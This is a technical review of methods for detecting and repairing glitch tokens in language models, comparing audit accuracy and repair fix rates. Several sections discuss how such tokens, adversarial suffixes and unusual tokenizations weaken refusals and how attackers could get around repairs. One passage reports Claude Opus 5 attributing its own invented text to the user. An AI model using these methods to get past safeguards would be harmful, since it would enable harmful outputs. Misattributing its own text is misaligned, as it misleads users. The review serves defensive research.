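If a token's position in the embedding table marked it as a weak point, a developer could find it by inspecting the table before releasing the model. Several embedding audits do something close to this. Most of them pick out suspicious tokens from the model's weights or predictions, then prompt the model to see whether it can handle them. The better audits are quite good at finding tokens that a model can't repeat, and they take little compute, but that doesn't mean they also find the tokens that help an attacker. Published counts of faulty tokens also vary widely, from 20 to 6,425 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

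An audit's accuracy has two measures: recall, the share of all faulty tokens that the audit flags, and precision, the share of flagged tokens that are faulty. Dividing precision by the share of faulty tokens in the whole vocabulary gives the improvement over picking tokens at random.

### Ranking tokens by length or direction

Magikarp, Land and Bartolo's tool, first turns each token back into text and tokenizes that text again. If the original token doesn't come back, no ordinary text can produce it, and the tool sets it aside. It also sets aside tokens that contain only part of a character, because they are hard to put in a prompt.

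It then ranks the remaining tokens. In an untied model, the tokens with the shortest input rows come first. In a tied model, the tool needs a set $R$ of tokens that are known to be unused, such as numbered placeholders. It averages their rows and ranks every other token by its cosine distance from the average, smallest first:

$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} u_i, \qquad d_i = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_{\text{ref}}\|}.$$

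Finally, the tool tests the top 2% of the ranking with three prompts that make repetition very easy. One of them shows the model 19 correct copies of the token before asking for another. The tool confirms a token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% on all three prompts.

Land and Bartolo checked this procedure on OLMo v1.7 by also prompting the model with all 49,575 eligible tokens. The full test confirmed 191 faulty tokens, and 175 of them were in the top 2% of the ranking (993 tokens). This gives a recall of 92% and a precision of 18%, about 46 times better than chance, compared with 50 times for a perfect ranking. Testing only the top 2% took about 3,000 short prompts instead of nearly 149,000. Row length also tracked how often each token occurred in the training data, over ten orders of magnitude.

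This is the most convincing validation of any audit, but it covers only one model, whose training happens to shrink unused rows. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay on its embeddings, so Land and Bartolo had to rank its tokens by their output rows. Output rows also worked slightly better on Mistral-7B, where ranking by them led to 63 confirmed tokens, compared with 53 when ranking by the length of the embedding rows.

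The 2% cut also limits how many faulty tokens the tool can find. On Qwen1.5 32B, it confirmed 2,450 of the 2,966 tokens it tested as faulty, or 83%. With a rate that high inside the cut, there were probably many more faulty tokens just outside it, so the tool's counts are best read as minimums.

### An audit that uses length alone

A simpler audit would flag the shortest rows in any table, tied or not. Quemy ran Magikarp on two models and counted how many of the confirmed tokens were in the shortest tenth of the rows, which provides the figures needed to calculate how accurate this audit would be.

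| Audit | Tokens flagged | Confirmed tokens among them | Recall | Precision | Improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo v1.7, shortest 2% | 993 | 175 of 191 | 92% | 18% | 46 times |
| GPT-2, shortest 10% | 5,026 | 50 of 97 | 52% | 1.0% | 5 times |
| Pythia-6.9B, shortest 10% | about 5,040 | 36 of 36 | 100% | 0.7% | 10 times |

In GPT-2, flagging the shortest tenth of token embeddings finds 50 of the 97 confirmed faulty tokens, a recall of 52%. But it flags 5,026 tokens in total, so precision is only 1%. Length does carry some information, since confirmed tokens make up 0.19% of the 50,257-token vocabulary and the shortest tenth contains about five times as many as a random tenth would.

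The perfect recall on Pythia-6.9B is uninformative. Pythia is untied, so Magikarp only prompted the model with tokens from the shortest 2% of rows, all of which are in the shortest tenth by definition. Neither audit would have found a faulty token with a longer row. The GPT-2 comparison is fairer because Magikarp ranks tied tables by direction. The two rankings generally have little in common there. Only 6% of the tokens in the most suspicious tenth by direction are also in the shortest tenth, compared with the 10% expected if the rankings were unrelated.

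The list of confirmed faulty tokens also varies between audits. Quemy confirmed 36 in Pythia-6.9B, while Land and Bartolo report 14 for what they call Pythia 6.7B.

Low precision is tolerable if the developer then tests the flagged tokens with prompts, because running three short prompts for each of 5,026 tokens takes little work. Low precision matters much more if the developer blocks the flagged tokens without testing them. In GPT-2, the shortest rows belong to frequent tokens, so blocking them would remove a lot of everyday vocabulary to get rid of 50 faulty tokens.

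### Searching by cluster

GlitchHunter, which Li and colleagues introduced in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, relies on their observation that glitch tokens lie close together in the table. It works in a loop:

1. Link each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer ones.
2. Split the resulting network into tightly linked groups, using a method called the Leiden algorithm.
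3. Prompt the model with about 5% of the tokens in each group, and keep the groups where any of them fail.
4. Repeat with the tokens that remain, until no more groups drop out.

Li and colleagues report that GlitchHunter averaged 99.4% precision and 63.2% recall across eight models. It used 0.54 million tokens of text, while a full test of the vocabulary used an average of 2.03 million and took 365 minutes. The paper gives GlitchHunter's average running time as 73 minutes, although the eight individual times average 83.

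The high precision is hard to explain, because the published procedure keeps a whole group of tokens after testing a small sample of it, and so should also keep many normal tokens. One of the comparison methods selects half of the vocabulary at random, which should find about half of the glitch tokens, but its reported average is 39%. Something in the evaluation seems to be wrong, though it may not affect every figure.

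Another comparison method groups the tokens by k-means and flags the group nearest the centre of the embedding space. Its precision was 30% and its recall 24%, when about 4% of the tokens were faulty on average. So tokens in this group were several times more likely than others to be faulty, but about three quarters of the faulty tokens were elsewhere. The method did well even on GPT2-xl, where Rumbelow and Watkins had found the odd tokens among the farthest from the centroid, perhaps because "centre" here means the origin.

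### Searching by uncertainty

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, look for tokens that leave the model unsure what to write. They ask the model to repeat a token $t$ and measure the entropy of its next-token prediction,

$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid t)\,\log p(v \mid t),$$

which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Computing this for the whole vocabulary would be slow, so the search moves through the table in small steps. From a current token $c$, it takes the 32 nearest tokens and estimates the entropy of each from the gradient at $c$:

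$$\hat{H}(t) = H(c) + \nabla H(c) \cdot (e_t - e_c).$$

The search tests the eight tokens with the highest estimated entropy, then moves to the one with the highest measured entropy. A token counts as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it under three differently worded prompts.

The next table gives the number of glitch tokens among the first 2,000 that each method selected, for five of the ten models tested.

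| Model | GlitchHunter | Magikarp | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Mistral-7B | 19 | 130 | 302 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 45 | 983 | 1,089 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Average of all ten models | 83 | 886 | 980 |

GlitchMiner found 10.7% more glitch tokens than Magikarp overall. Nearly four fifths of the gain came from the first three models in the table, and on the other seven the two methods found almost the same number. When each method could test only 1,000 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, Magikarp found 664 glitch tokens and GlitchMiner found 568. These figures measure precision (49% for GlitchMiner at 2,000 tokens) but not recall, because nobody tested the rest of each vocabulary.

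GlitchHunter's precision in this test is about 4%, compared with 99% in its developers' own test. The results differ partly because GlitchHunter returns an unordered set, so its "first 2,000" tokens aren't its best guesses, and partly because Wu and colleagues define glitch tokens much more strictly. Even so, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the 99% figure.

GlitchMiner may depend on a pattern in the embeddings, although Wu and colleagues present it as an alternative to methods that do. By default, the search starts at the shortest row in the table and moves between nearest neighbours. In some untied tables, nearly all the nearest neighbours are in a hub of short rows, so if the search uses Euclidean distance, it could keep returning to short rows whatever their entropy. This would also fit the finding that the search works about as well from a random start on most models. Repeating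 the search with neighbours chosen by cosine would show how much the entropy contributes.

Entropy seems to help distinguish glitch tokens from normal ones. In the 2024 version of *GlitchMiner*, Wu and colleagues found that glitch tokens had higher average entropy in every model they tested. But a search for high entropy will tend to miss tokens that a model misreads with confidence, as ChatGPT did when it read " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute".

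### How the count depends on the definition

GlitchQuiz tests every token instead of selecting candidates first. Tang and colleagues introduced it in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, which reports that it surpasses earlier detection methods. *GlitchPatch*, also by Tang and colleagues, used its three tasks (repeating, spelling and counting) to test the whole vocabulary of ten models. A token is classed as a glitch token if the model makes a mistake on any of the tasks. No token is skipped, but precision and recall lose their meaning because the test itself defines which tokens are faulty. GlitchQuiz also requires the most computation of the methods. Testing Gemma-4's 262,144 tokens on all three tasks takes about 786,000 prompts.

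These tests flag between 11.86% and 19.50% of the vocabulary. By contrast, vauban's developers flagged only 0.3% to 0.6% of the tokens they sampled from two small Qwen2.5 models. They set the entropy threshold three standard deviations above the average for common, well-behaved tokens, at 4.39 for the smaller model and 3.55 for the larger. Even this strict test raised false alarms on the larger model, where it flagged 1.0% of the well-behaved tokens, a higher share than in the random sample. Scanning roughly 4,000 tokens took 4 minutes on one model and 10 on the other, so scanning the full vocabulary would take a few hours.

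Those two results come from different models. LLaMA-2 offers a closer comparison, because four groups have tested its 7-billion-parameter version.

| Who ran the test | What counts as faulty | Tokens tested | Faulty tokens | Share of the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Probability always below 1% | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Wu and colleagues | Not repeated under any of three prompts | 2,000 | 532 | 1.7% |
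| Li and colleagues | Fails repetition, spelling or counting | All | about 2,300 | 7.2% |
| GlitchProber's developers | Fails repetition | All | 6,425 | 20.1% |

The top two counts are minimums, and Land and Bartolo tested the base model while the others tested the chat version. But the bottom two rows both cover the chat model's full vocabulary, and the one-task test flags nearly three times as many tokens as the three-task test. The wording of the prompts and the scoring of the answers must therefore strongly affect the counts. Li and colleagues gave the model worked examples and wrote the start of its answer, which makes the tasks easier.

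Strict scoring might also explain why GlitchQuiz's repetition task alone flags at least 6.8% of every vocabulary. The answer must match the token byte for byte, so a model that drops the space in front of a word could fail. Land and Bartolo noticed that models often leave this space out, so they varied their prompts to allow for it.

The broader definitions include ordinary words. Li and colleagues' examples include "hierarchy", which GPT-3.5 misspelled, and the common German word "wurden". They also found that glitch tokens made up, on average, more than 2% of the text in three collections of chat and instruction data. Tokens that common can't all be ones the model hardly saw in training. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat models use the same tokenizer but share only about a third of their glitch tokens, less than one would expect if gaps in the training data were the main cause.

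### Whether miscounted letters mark a weak point

The counting task is the most doubtful part of the definition. A model reads tokens instead of letters, so it must have learned how many characters each token contains. A wrong count could reflect an ordinary gap in that learning rather than a fault in the token.

Tang and colleagues disagree because at least 80% to 88% of each vocabulary passes the task, which suggests that the failures belong to particular tokens. But a general weakness would also show up mainly on certain tokens, such as long or foreign ones. A comparison with well-trained tokens of the same length and script would help tell the two explanations apart.

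The published counts allow another check, because Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 each come in two sizes with the same tokenizer. The larger model should fail about as often as the smaller one if the failures come from a badly built vocabulary, and less often if they come from a general limit on ability.

| Model | Fails repetition | Repeats the token but can't spell it | Fails only counting |
|---|---|---|---|
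| Llama-3.1-8B | 11,733 | 4,846 | 5,447 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10,049 | 3,439 | 2,390 |
| Change | −14% | −29% | −56% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 23,464 | 11,688 | 13,135 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21,740 | 7,820 | 6,485 |
| Change | −7% | −33% | −51% |

In both families, the larger model makes less than half as many counting-only mistakes but nearly as many repetition mistakes. This suggests that most counting-only mistakes come from the model's limited ability to count, while repetition mistakes depend more on the token. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a larger model may also learn more about a rare token from the same few examples.

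Dropping the tokens that fail only the counting task would shorten GlitchQuiz's lists by 15% to 29%, but it wouldn't solve the main problem, because even a token that a model can't repeat may not help an attacker. Tang and colleagues could check this with data they already have, by splitting the unsafe-output rates in *GlitchPatch* by the task each token failed. If tokens that fail only the counting task produce as many unsafe answers as the rest, then either the counting task detects something relevant to safety, or almost any unusual token has the same effect.

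### Odd behaviour and attack success

In all of these audits, a flagged token is confirmed as faulty if the model fails to repeat, spell or count it, or becomes very uncertain about it. Security tools use a similar standard. For example, garak, an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses, includes a test built on known glitch tokens, and its stated goal is to "make the model fail to repeat a word". Many of the test's strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", come from GPT-2's vocabulary, and a model with another tokenizer may split them into ordinary pieces.

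An audit could meet this standard perfectly and still not help against attacks. The most effective single character in Lin and colleagues' attack on Vicuna was a space, and the punctuation that forms attention sinks in LLaMA-2 is among the most common tokens in text. There is no reason to expect a search for under-trained rows to flag either. Most of the tokens it does flag may be harmless. Tang and colleagues' tests with harmful requests don't settle whether they are, because the tests didn't include tokens that had passed the quiz.

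LLaMA-2 provides one small link between an audit and an attack. Land and Bartolo confirmed that "Mediabestanden" and "oreferrer" are under-trained in that model, and both are among the five glitch tokens that Geiping and colleagues noticed in their GCG attacks. A random 2% of the vocabulary would contain 0.1 of the five on average. The overlap is less impressive than this comparison suggests, because Geiping and colleagues picked the five for looking like glitch tokens, which Magikarp is designed to find.

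It does help explain how GCG came to propose these tokens, which it should rarely do if their rows are very short. LLaMA-2 is untied, so Magikarp tested only the shortest 2% of its rows, and at least two of the five tokens must be in that group. Their lengths are therefore less likely to be entirely ordinary, but they could still be long enough for GCG to propose them, because a row can be among the shortest without being very short. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, Quemy found that the row at the 1st percentile of length is 85% as long as the median row.

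Audits that look for undertrained tokens can also miss problems caused by too much training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* analyses the output matrix without running the model, and suggests adding this step to glitch-token detectors because it takes little computation. Its most troubling results in Qwen2.5-1.5B are groups of ethically questionable words whose strong effect on the matrix suggests they appeared often in the training text. All of these methods look for accidental faults, but researchers showed in January 2026 that someone can deliberately plant a token that looks statistically normal.

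### Testing an audit against attacks

To test whether an audit predicts which tokens work in attacks, researchers would have to rank the tokens before attacking. They could use a few models to choose a cut-off and a geometric score, such as row length, hub count or distance from unused rows. They would then apply both unchanged to other models, including ones with tied and untied embeddings and different tokenizers. Unless they separate choosing the score from testing it, they could too easily find some property that the successful tokens happen to share.

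On each new model, researchers would insert flagged tokens, and unflagged tokens of similar frequency, length and script, at the same place in the same harmful requests. They would also run the requests with no added token, and have a judge read each answer in full. If 10% of answers were harmful with the unflagged tokens, detecting a rise to 15% with the flagged ones would take about 700 answers in each group, and more if the same few tokens or requests kept recurring. Teams that have already run hundreds of thousands of quiz prompts could easily run this many.

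Some attacks, such as GCG, search for their own tokens. Removing the flagged tokens from GCG's allowed set should weaken it more than removing the same number of similar unflagged tokens.

The results could be used to calculate each audit's recall for attacks, which isn't known for any of them now. Suppose that 100 of a model's 50,000 tokens weaken refusals, and that an audit flags 1,000 tokens. Flagging tokens at random would catch about 2 of the 100, while an audit that found them as well as Magikarp found the tokens OLMo couldn't repeat would catch about 92.

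## Glitch tokens in released models, and what repairing them achieves

Researchers can audit open models directly, but public evidence of glitch tokens in the largest commercial models comes mostly from a few posts. Tang and colleagues cite three of them in *GlitchPatch* as signs that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6. Only the GPT-5 post examines an embedding table, and the behaviour in Opus 5 probably has a cause other than glitch tokens.

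### Reports on GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6

OpenAI keeps GPT-5's weights private, but in 2025 it released gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. The *gpt-oss* model card describes the training text only as trillions of tokens with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. In *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data*, Finke (2025) used the lengths of gpt-oss's embedding rows as a clue to what the text contained, and concluded that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites.

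A reader objected that many factors affect a row's length, so the conclusion would need controlled experiments. That seems right, since Quemy found no consistent link between length and frequency in untied tables. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* does give some separate evidence that gpt-oss has glitch tokens. It applies its score to the output matrix of the 120-billion-parameter version and recovers a Chinese token that users had already reported as one. One recovered token isn't enough to estimate how many others the score misses.

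*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) describes what happens when a prompt introduces some text with a short everyday phrase and then ends. Claude Opus 5 often wrote the missing text itself, including invented conversations, stories and weak mathematical proofs. When asked about it, the model attributed the text to the user. Hruss first suspected a leak of other people's prompts, then decided that the model was completing what looked like an unfinished document, as models do before they are trained as assistants.

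None of this requires a badly trained token. *What Claude Saw Below* also describes the trigger as an unfinished thought, and *I sent Claude Opus 5* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) reports 649 trials with plain punctuation, one of which produced roughly 5,000 tokens about a cartographer. The post repeats another user's explanation that the model treats the user's turn as incomplete. The pieces of chat markers in Geiping and colleagues' GCG attacks can have a similar effect, causing a model to misidentify who is speaking. Tang and colleagues' use of the case as an example of a glitch token is therefore doubtful.

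The GPT-6 case is a user's bug report about an endless repetition loop, and such loops can also occur without glitch tokens. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that Claude Opus 4.6 filled about a thousand tokens of its reasoning with "are", one of the most common words in English. A forum reply describes this as a known problem that had also affected DeepSeek and Codex models. To show that a glitch token caused a loop, one would have to find the token and show that it reliably starts the loop while the same text tokenized differently doesn't.

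A single reproducible case proves that a current model has a fault, but it doesn't show what share of prompts the fault affects or whether anyone has used it in an attack. One commenter on Hruss's post wrote that the trick could get Opus 5 past its guardrails, but gave no example. Tang and colleagues' disclosure to nine providers is more relevant to security because it followed tests with harmful requests. But the disclosure shows only that researchers warned the providers, and attackers may never have tried the method.

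### Testing closed models without their weights

An outsider can learn a lot about a closed model if its tokenizer is public. The gpt-oss tokenizer has 201,088 tokens and extends the one OpenAI used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. Anyone can look up which strings are single tokens, use the open gpt-oss weights to choose suspicious ones, and ask a closed model with the same vocabulary to repeat them. Even without the open weights, testing every token once would take only about 200,000 short requests.

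The open model can't substitute for the closed one, though. Models with the same tokenizer, such as GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, can have very different numbers of under-trained tokens. The embedding rows depend on the training text and the optimiser, and two models from one company may differ in both.

Outsiders also test a whole service, including hidden instructions and other software around the model. One commenter on Hruss's post got the odd behaviour about 70% of the time. Another failed more than 30 times on Anthropic's chat website, then succeeded through the API, and a third reported that the trick had stopped working on the website. Anthropic may have changed something there without changing the model's weights. Outsiders can therefore confirm that a string causes trouble, but the provider has to check whether the string's embedding row is unusual and whether moving it helps.

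### Preventing unused tokens before training

Unused tokens come from a mismatch between the vocabulary and the training text, so developers can prevent them by changing either one. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes changing the training text. Before training a family of models with up to 120 billion parameters, Shravan counted how often each of the 131,072 tokens in the vocabulary occurred in the corpus and found that a large group never occurred.

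Many of these were the native digits of Indian scripts. The vocabulary had tokens for them, but the source texts used the digits 0 to 9 even within passages in Indian languages. Others were tokens for tab indentation and Windows line endings, which earlier cleaning had removed from the code. Shravan swapped in native digits at about 4.7 million places and added code from operating-system kernels, firmware and similar projects, where tabs and Windows line endings are common. The digit swap affected roughly one token in 240,000 in a planned corpus of about 1.12 trillion tokens.

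An earlier audit of the same tokenizer had not prevented the problem. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) reports that its developers started from a cropped version of an OpenAI vocabulary, counted how often each entry occurred in 1.045 billion tokens of mostly Indian-language text, and removed the 2,372 entries that never occurred. But a token can occur in an audit sample and be missing from the training text, or the other way round, so the count has to cover the text used to train the model.

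A count above zero is also weak evidence that a token was well trained. Shravan notes that the planned corpus was larger than what any single run consumed, so some tokens may have had less training than their counts suggest. The models are also unusual in computing each input vector from the token's bytes through a shared trained projection, so an unused token has no untrained input row of its own. The same audit would probably matter more in a model with an ordinary embedding table.

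Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, changed the vocabulary instead. They studied tokenizers for computer code, where one large project can repeat a name so often that the name becomes a token. StarCoder2, for example, has a token for a long variable name that contains a misspelled "Lorem ipsum", the usual placeholder text. Ordinary byte-pair encoding merges the pair of units with the highest count $F$. Their best variant merges the pair with the highest value of

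$$F \cdot \log R \cdot L,$$

where $R$ is the number of code repositories that contain the pair and $L$ is the number of programming languages. A pair that occurs 10,000 times in a single repository scores 0, because $\log 1 = 0$. A pair that occurs 1,000 times across 50 repositories and four languages scores about 15,600.

Chizhov and colleagues then trained a 100-million-parameter model with each tokenizer and ran Land and Bartolo's repetition test on the 646 most suspicious tokens. The model with the ordinary tokenizer failed on 640 of them, and the model with the new one failed on 44. Since the first model failed on almost every tested token, it probably had many more faulty tokens that were not tested. The new tokenizer also compressed unseen code slightly better, even without the removed tokens.

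This is a very large improvement, but the baseline may be unusually bad. The ordinary tokenizer learned its vocabulary from only 36,052 files, a random 0.25% of the text used to train the models, and one project can easily dominate such a small sample. Commercial tokenizers may improve less. The experiment also can't measure the effect on attacks, because small models trained only on code have no refusals to weaken.

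Most of the 44 remaining tokens are fragments such as "OOLEAN" and "scriptors", which the tokenizer needs to build "BOOLEAN" and "descriptors". These fragments also complicate the most obvious repair.

### Why deleting merge rules harms normal tokens

Training a model to follow instructions doesn't reliably repair its vocabulary. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* compares the output matrices of Gemma-2-2B before and after this training and finds them nearly identical in structure. A developer who discovers glitch tokens in a finished model therefore has to repair them separately.

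One way to repair glitch tokens is to stop the tokenizer from producing them. Byte-pair encoding builds a token by following a list of merge rules, so deleting the last rule for a glitch token makes the tokenizer leave the string in two pieces. Tang and colleagues tried this for every glitch token in two models and ended up with more glitch tokens than before. In Llama-3.1-8B, the deletions fixed about 8,100 glitch tokens but broke about 10,300 normal ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, they fixed about 12,000 and broke about 14,200.

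Deleting the rule that builds a glitch token can also break normal tokens, because longer tokens often depend on the same rule. In Qwen3.8-27B, the tokenizer uses the glitch token "rastructure" to build the normal token "Infrastructure". Without the rule, "Infrastructure" splits into three pieces, and the model fails the tests on a word it previously handled well. Llama-3.1-8B has almost five normal tokens for every glitch token, so breaking 9.7% of the normal tokens and fixing 36.8% of the glitch tokens means that more tokens are broken than fixed. Deleting more rules further down the tree broke still more normal tokens.

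### Four repairs compared over ten models

The other repairs do not change the merge rules. GlitchProber, by Zhang and colleagues, adjusts activations, the values a model computes as it processes a prompt. It finds neurons that are on for at least 99% of normal tokens, or off for at least 99%, and pushes them towards that usual state when a glitch token disturbs them. GlitchEdit blends the glitch token's embedding row with its neighbours' rows.

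Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, add a small trained correction to some of the later layers. Each affected weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + \lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,AB,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are narrow trained matrices, $r$ is their shared inner width, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The gate $\lambda$ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise. With $r = 4$, the correction adds less than 0.1% to the model's parameters.

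GlitchPatch changes only the token numbers that the tokenizer sends to the model. For each glitch token, it lists ways to spell the same bytes with normal tokens. It ranks these with a cheap estimate, then tries up to eight of them on twelve selection prompts about repeating, spelling and counting. The score of a split is

$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8},$$

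where $m_+$ is the number of prompts that the original token passed, $N_{\text{fix}}$ and $N_{\text{reg}}$ count the prompts that the split fixes and breaks, and $\Delta$ is the number of extra tokens. Suppose the original token passed four prompts. A split that fixes seven others but breaks one, with one extra token, scores 0.08. A split that fixes only six and breaks none, with two extra tokens, scores 0.50 and wins. The winner must also pass separate checks before it enters the table of replacements. "Infrastructure" isn't in that table, so it stays whole.

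Tang and colleagues compared all four methods on ten models. A token counts as fixed if it passes all three tasks after the repair.

| Repair | What it changes | Average fix rate | Range over the models | Normal tokens broken, of 1.58 million | Average preparation time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.6% | 12–36% | 382 | 2.2 hours | about 9% |
| GlitchEdit | Embedding rows | 58.4% | 51–66% | 182 | 4.3 hours | none |
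| GlitchCleaner | Later layers, through a gated add-on | 70.7% | 59–81% | 713 | 10.4 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | Token numbers in the input | 85.1% | 81–91% | 0 | 0.9 hours | under 0.1% |

GlitchPatch had the highest fix rate on every model, and it needs no access to the model's internals while the model is running. However, its replacement table is specific to one tokenizer and one set of weights, so the developer has to rebuild it after further training. Some tokens also have no alternative spelling. In Qwen3.8-27B, these make up 5% of the glitch tokens and are mostly single characters and bytes.

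The older methods did much better in earlier tests. Fan and colleagues report a fix rate of 86.9% for GlitchCleaner and quote 50.1% for GlitchProber. The gap may exist because they trained the add-on with the same wording that they used to identify glitch tokens, so it may partly have learned to answer that question. This seems more likely than a difference in tasks, because GlitchCleaner's rate in the newer comparison is only 68.3% even when only repetition failures count as glitch tokens. GlitchPatch could also benefit from overlap between its prompts, though less, since its selection prompts test the same three skills as the final evaluation in different words.

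Tang and colleagues also tested five of the models on answering questions about names containing glitch tokens, copying whole sentences, and completing code with glitch tokens as identifiers. Average accuracy was 45.2% without a repair, 57.9% with GlitchCleaner and 67.8% with GlitchPatch. The benefit extends beyond the quiz, but about a third of the answers were still wrong even with GlitchPatch. Without matching results for ordinary rare tokens, it's hard to know how many of those errors the glitch tokens caused.

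The repair seldom matters in everyday use. Over four standard benchmarks and ten models, GlitchPatch changed the input for 489 question attempts (1.5% of the total), which corrected five answers and introduced two new errors. Most tokens on these long lists therefore do little damage when a question doesn't depend on them.

### Unusual tokenisation as a possible new weakness

GlitchPatch splits text into tokens in ways that the tokenizer never would. Geh and colleagues (2025) found that unusual splits can themselves weaken refusals, as their attack AdvTok did in the test by Wolf and colleagues. A repair that adds such splits to prompts might therefore create a new weakness for attackers to exploit.

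GlitchPatch reduced unsafe outputs on all three models in the safety test, so re-encoding a typical glitch token appears safer than leaving it as it is. GlitchPatch re-encodes a single string and selects a split that the model reads correctly, whereas AdvTok searches over splits of a whole harmful request for one that gets an answer. A person who can only send text to a model can't run AdvTok directly, because the provider's tokenizer decides the split. GlitchPatch doesn't let that person choose splits freely either, since each glitch string has one fixed replacement.

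But an attacker would look for the worst replacement, and the average result is weak evidence of how bad that one is. Qwen3.8-27B has about 26,000 replacements, and a test with 1,000 requests can cover at most 4% of them. An attacker could also put many glitch strings in one prompt. GlitchPatch limits the extra tokens for each string but not for the whole prompt, so a large part of the text could be split into unusual pieces. The safety test used one glitch token per request and didn't include an attacker who knew the table.

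Developers could test for this fairly easily. Before accepting a replacement, they could insert it in a few harmful requests and reject it if the model refuses less often than with an ordinary rare word in the same place. They could also search combinations of glitch strings against the repaired model. If that search did no better than one over ordinary rare strings, the objection would be much weaker.

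### Attacks built from ordinary tokens

Even a repair that fixed every glitch token and created no new weakness would not stop attacks that don't use glitch tokens. Lin and colleagues' attack on Vicuna would still work, because it appends a single space. The attacks in which Geiping and colleagues restricted GCG to 94 keyboard characters would also still work, and so would an unfinished phrase like the one Hruss found.

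GlitchPatch gives no protection against an attack made of ordinary tokens, because it replaces only the tokens listed in its table. Let $T(x)$ be the usual tokenisation of a prompt $x$, and $R$ the replacement step. If the prompt contains no token in the table, then $R(T(x)) = T(x)$, so the model receives the same input and gives every answer the same probability as before. For the same reason, GlitchPatch does no harm to ordinary prompts. GlitchCleaner likewise neither harms ordinary prompts nor protects against these attacks when its gate stays at 0.

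The repair might break some existing suffixes by accident. The replacement table for Qwen3.8-27B covers more than a tenth of the vocabulary, so a suffix of 20 random tokens would contain at least one listed token about nine times in ten. Re-encoding even one token could stop an optimised suffix from working. But an attacker who can run the repaired model would repeat the search with the table in place, or leave out the listed tokens, and the restricted-vocabulary attacks suggest that this would put the attacker at little disadvantage.

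Stopping these attacks takes a defence that doesn't depend on which tokens they contain. Ben-Tov and colleagues' method, for example, weakens a suffix's influence on the last tokens before the answer. Because it acts on how information flows through the layers, it can work on a suffix of well-trained punctuation, whose embeddings a repair would leave unchanged.
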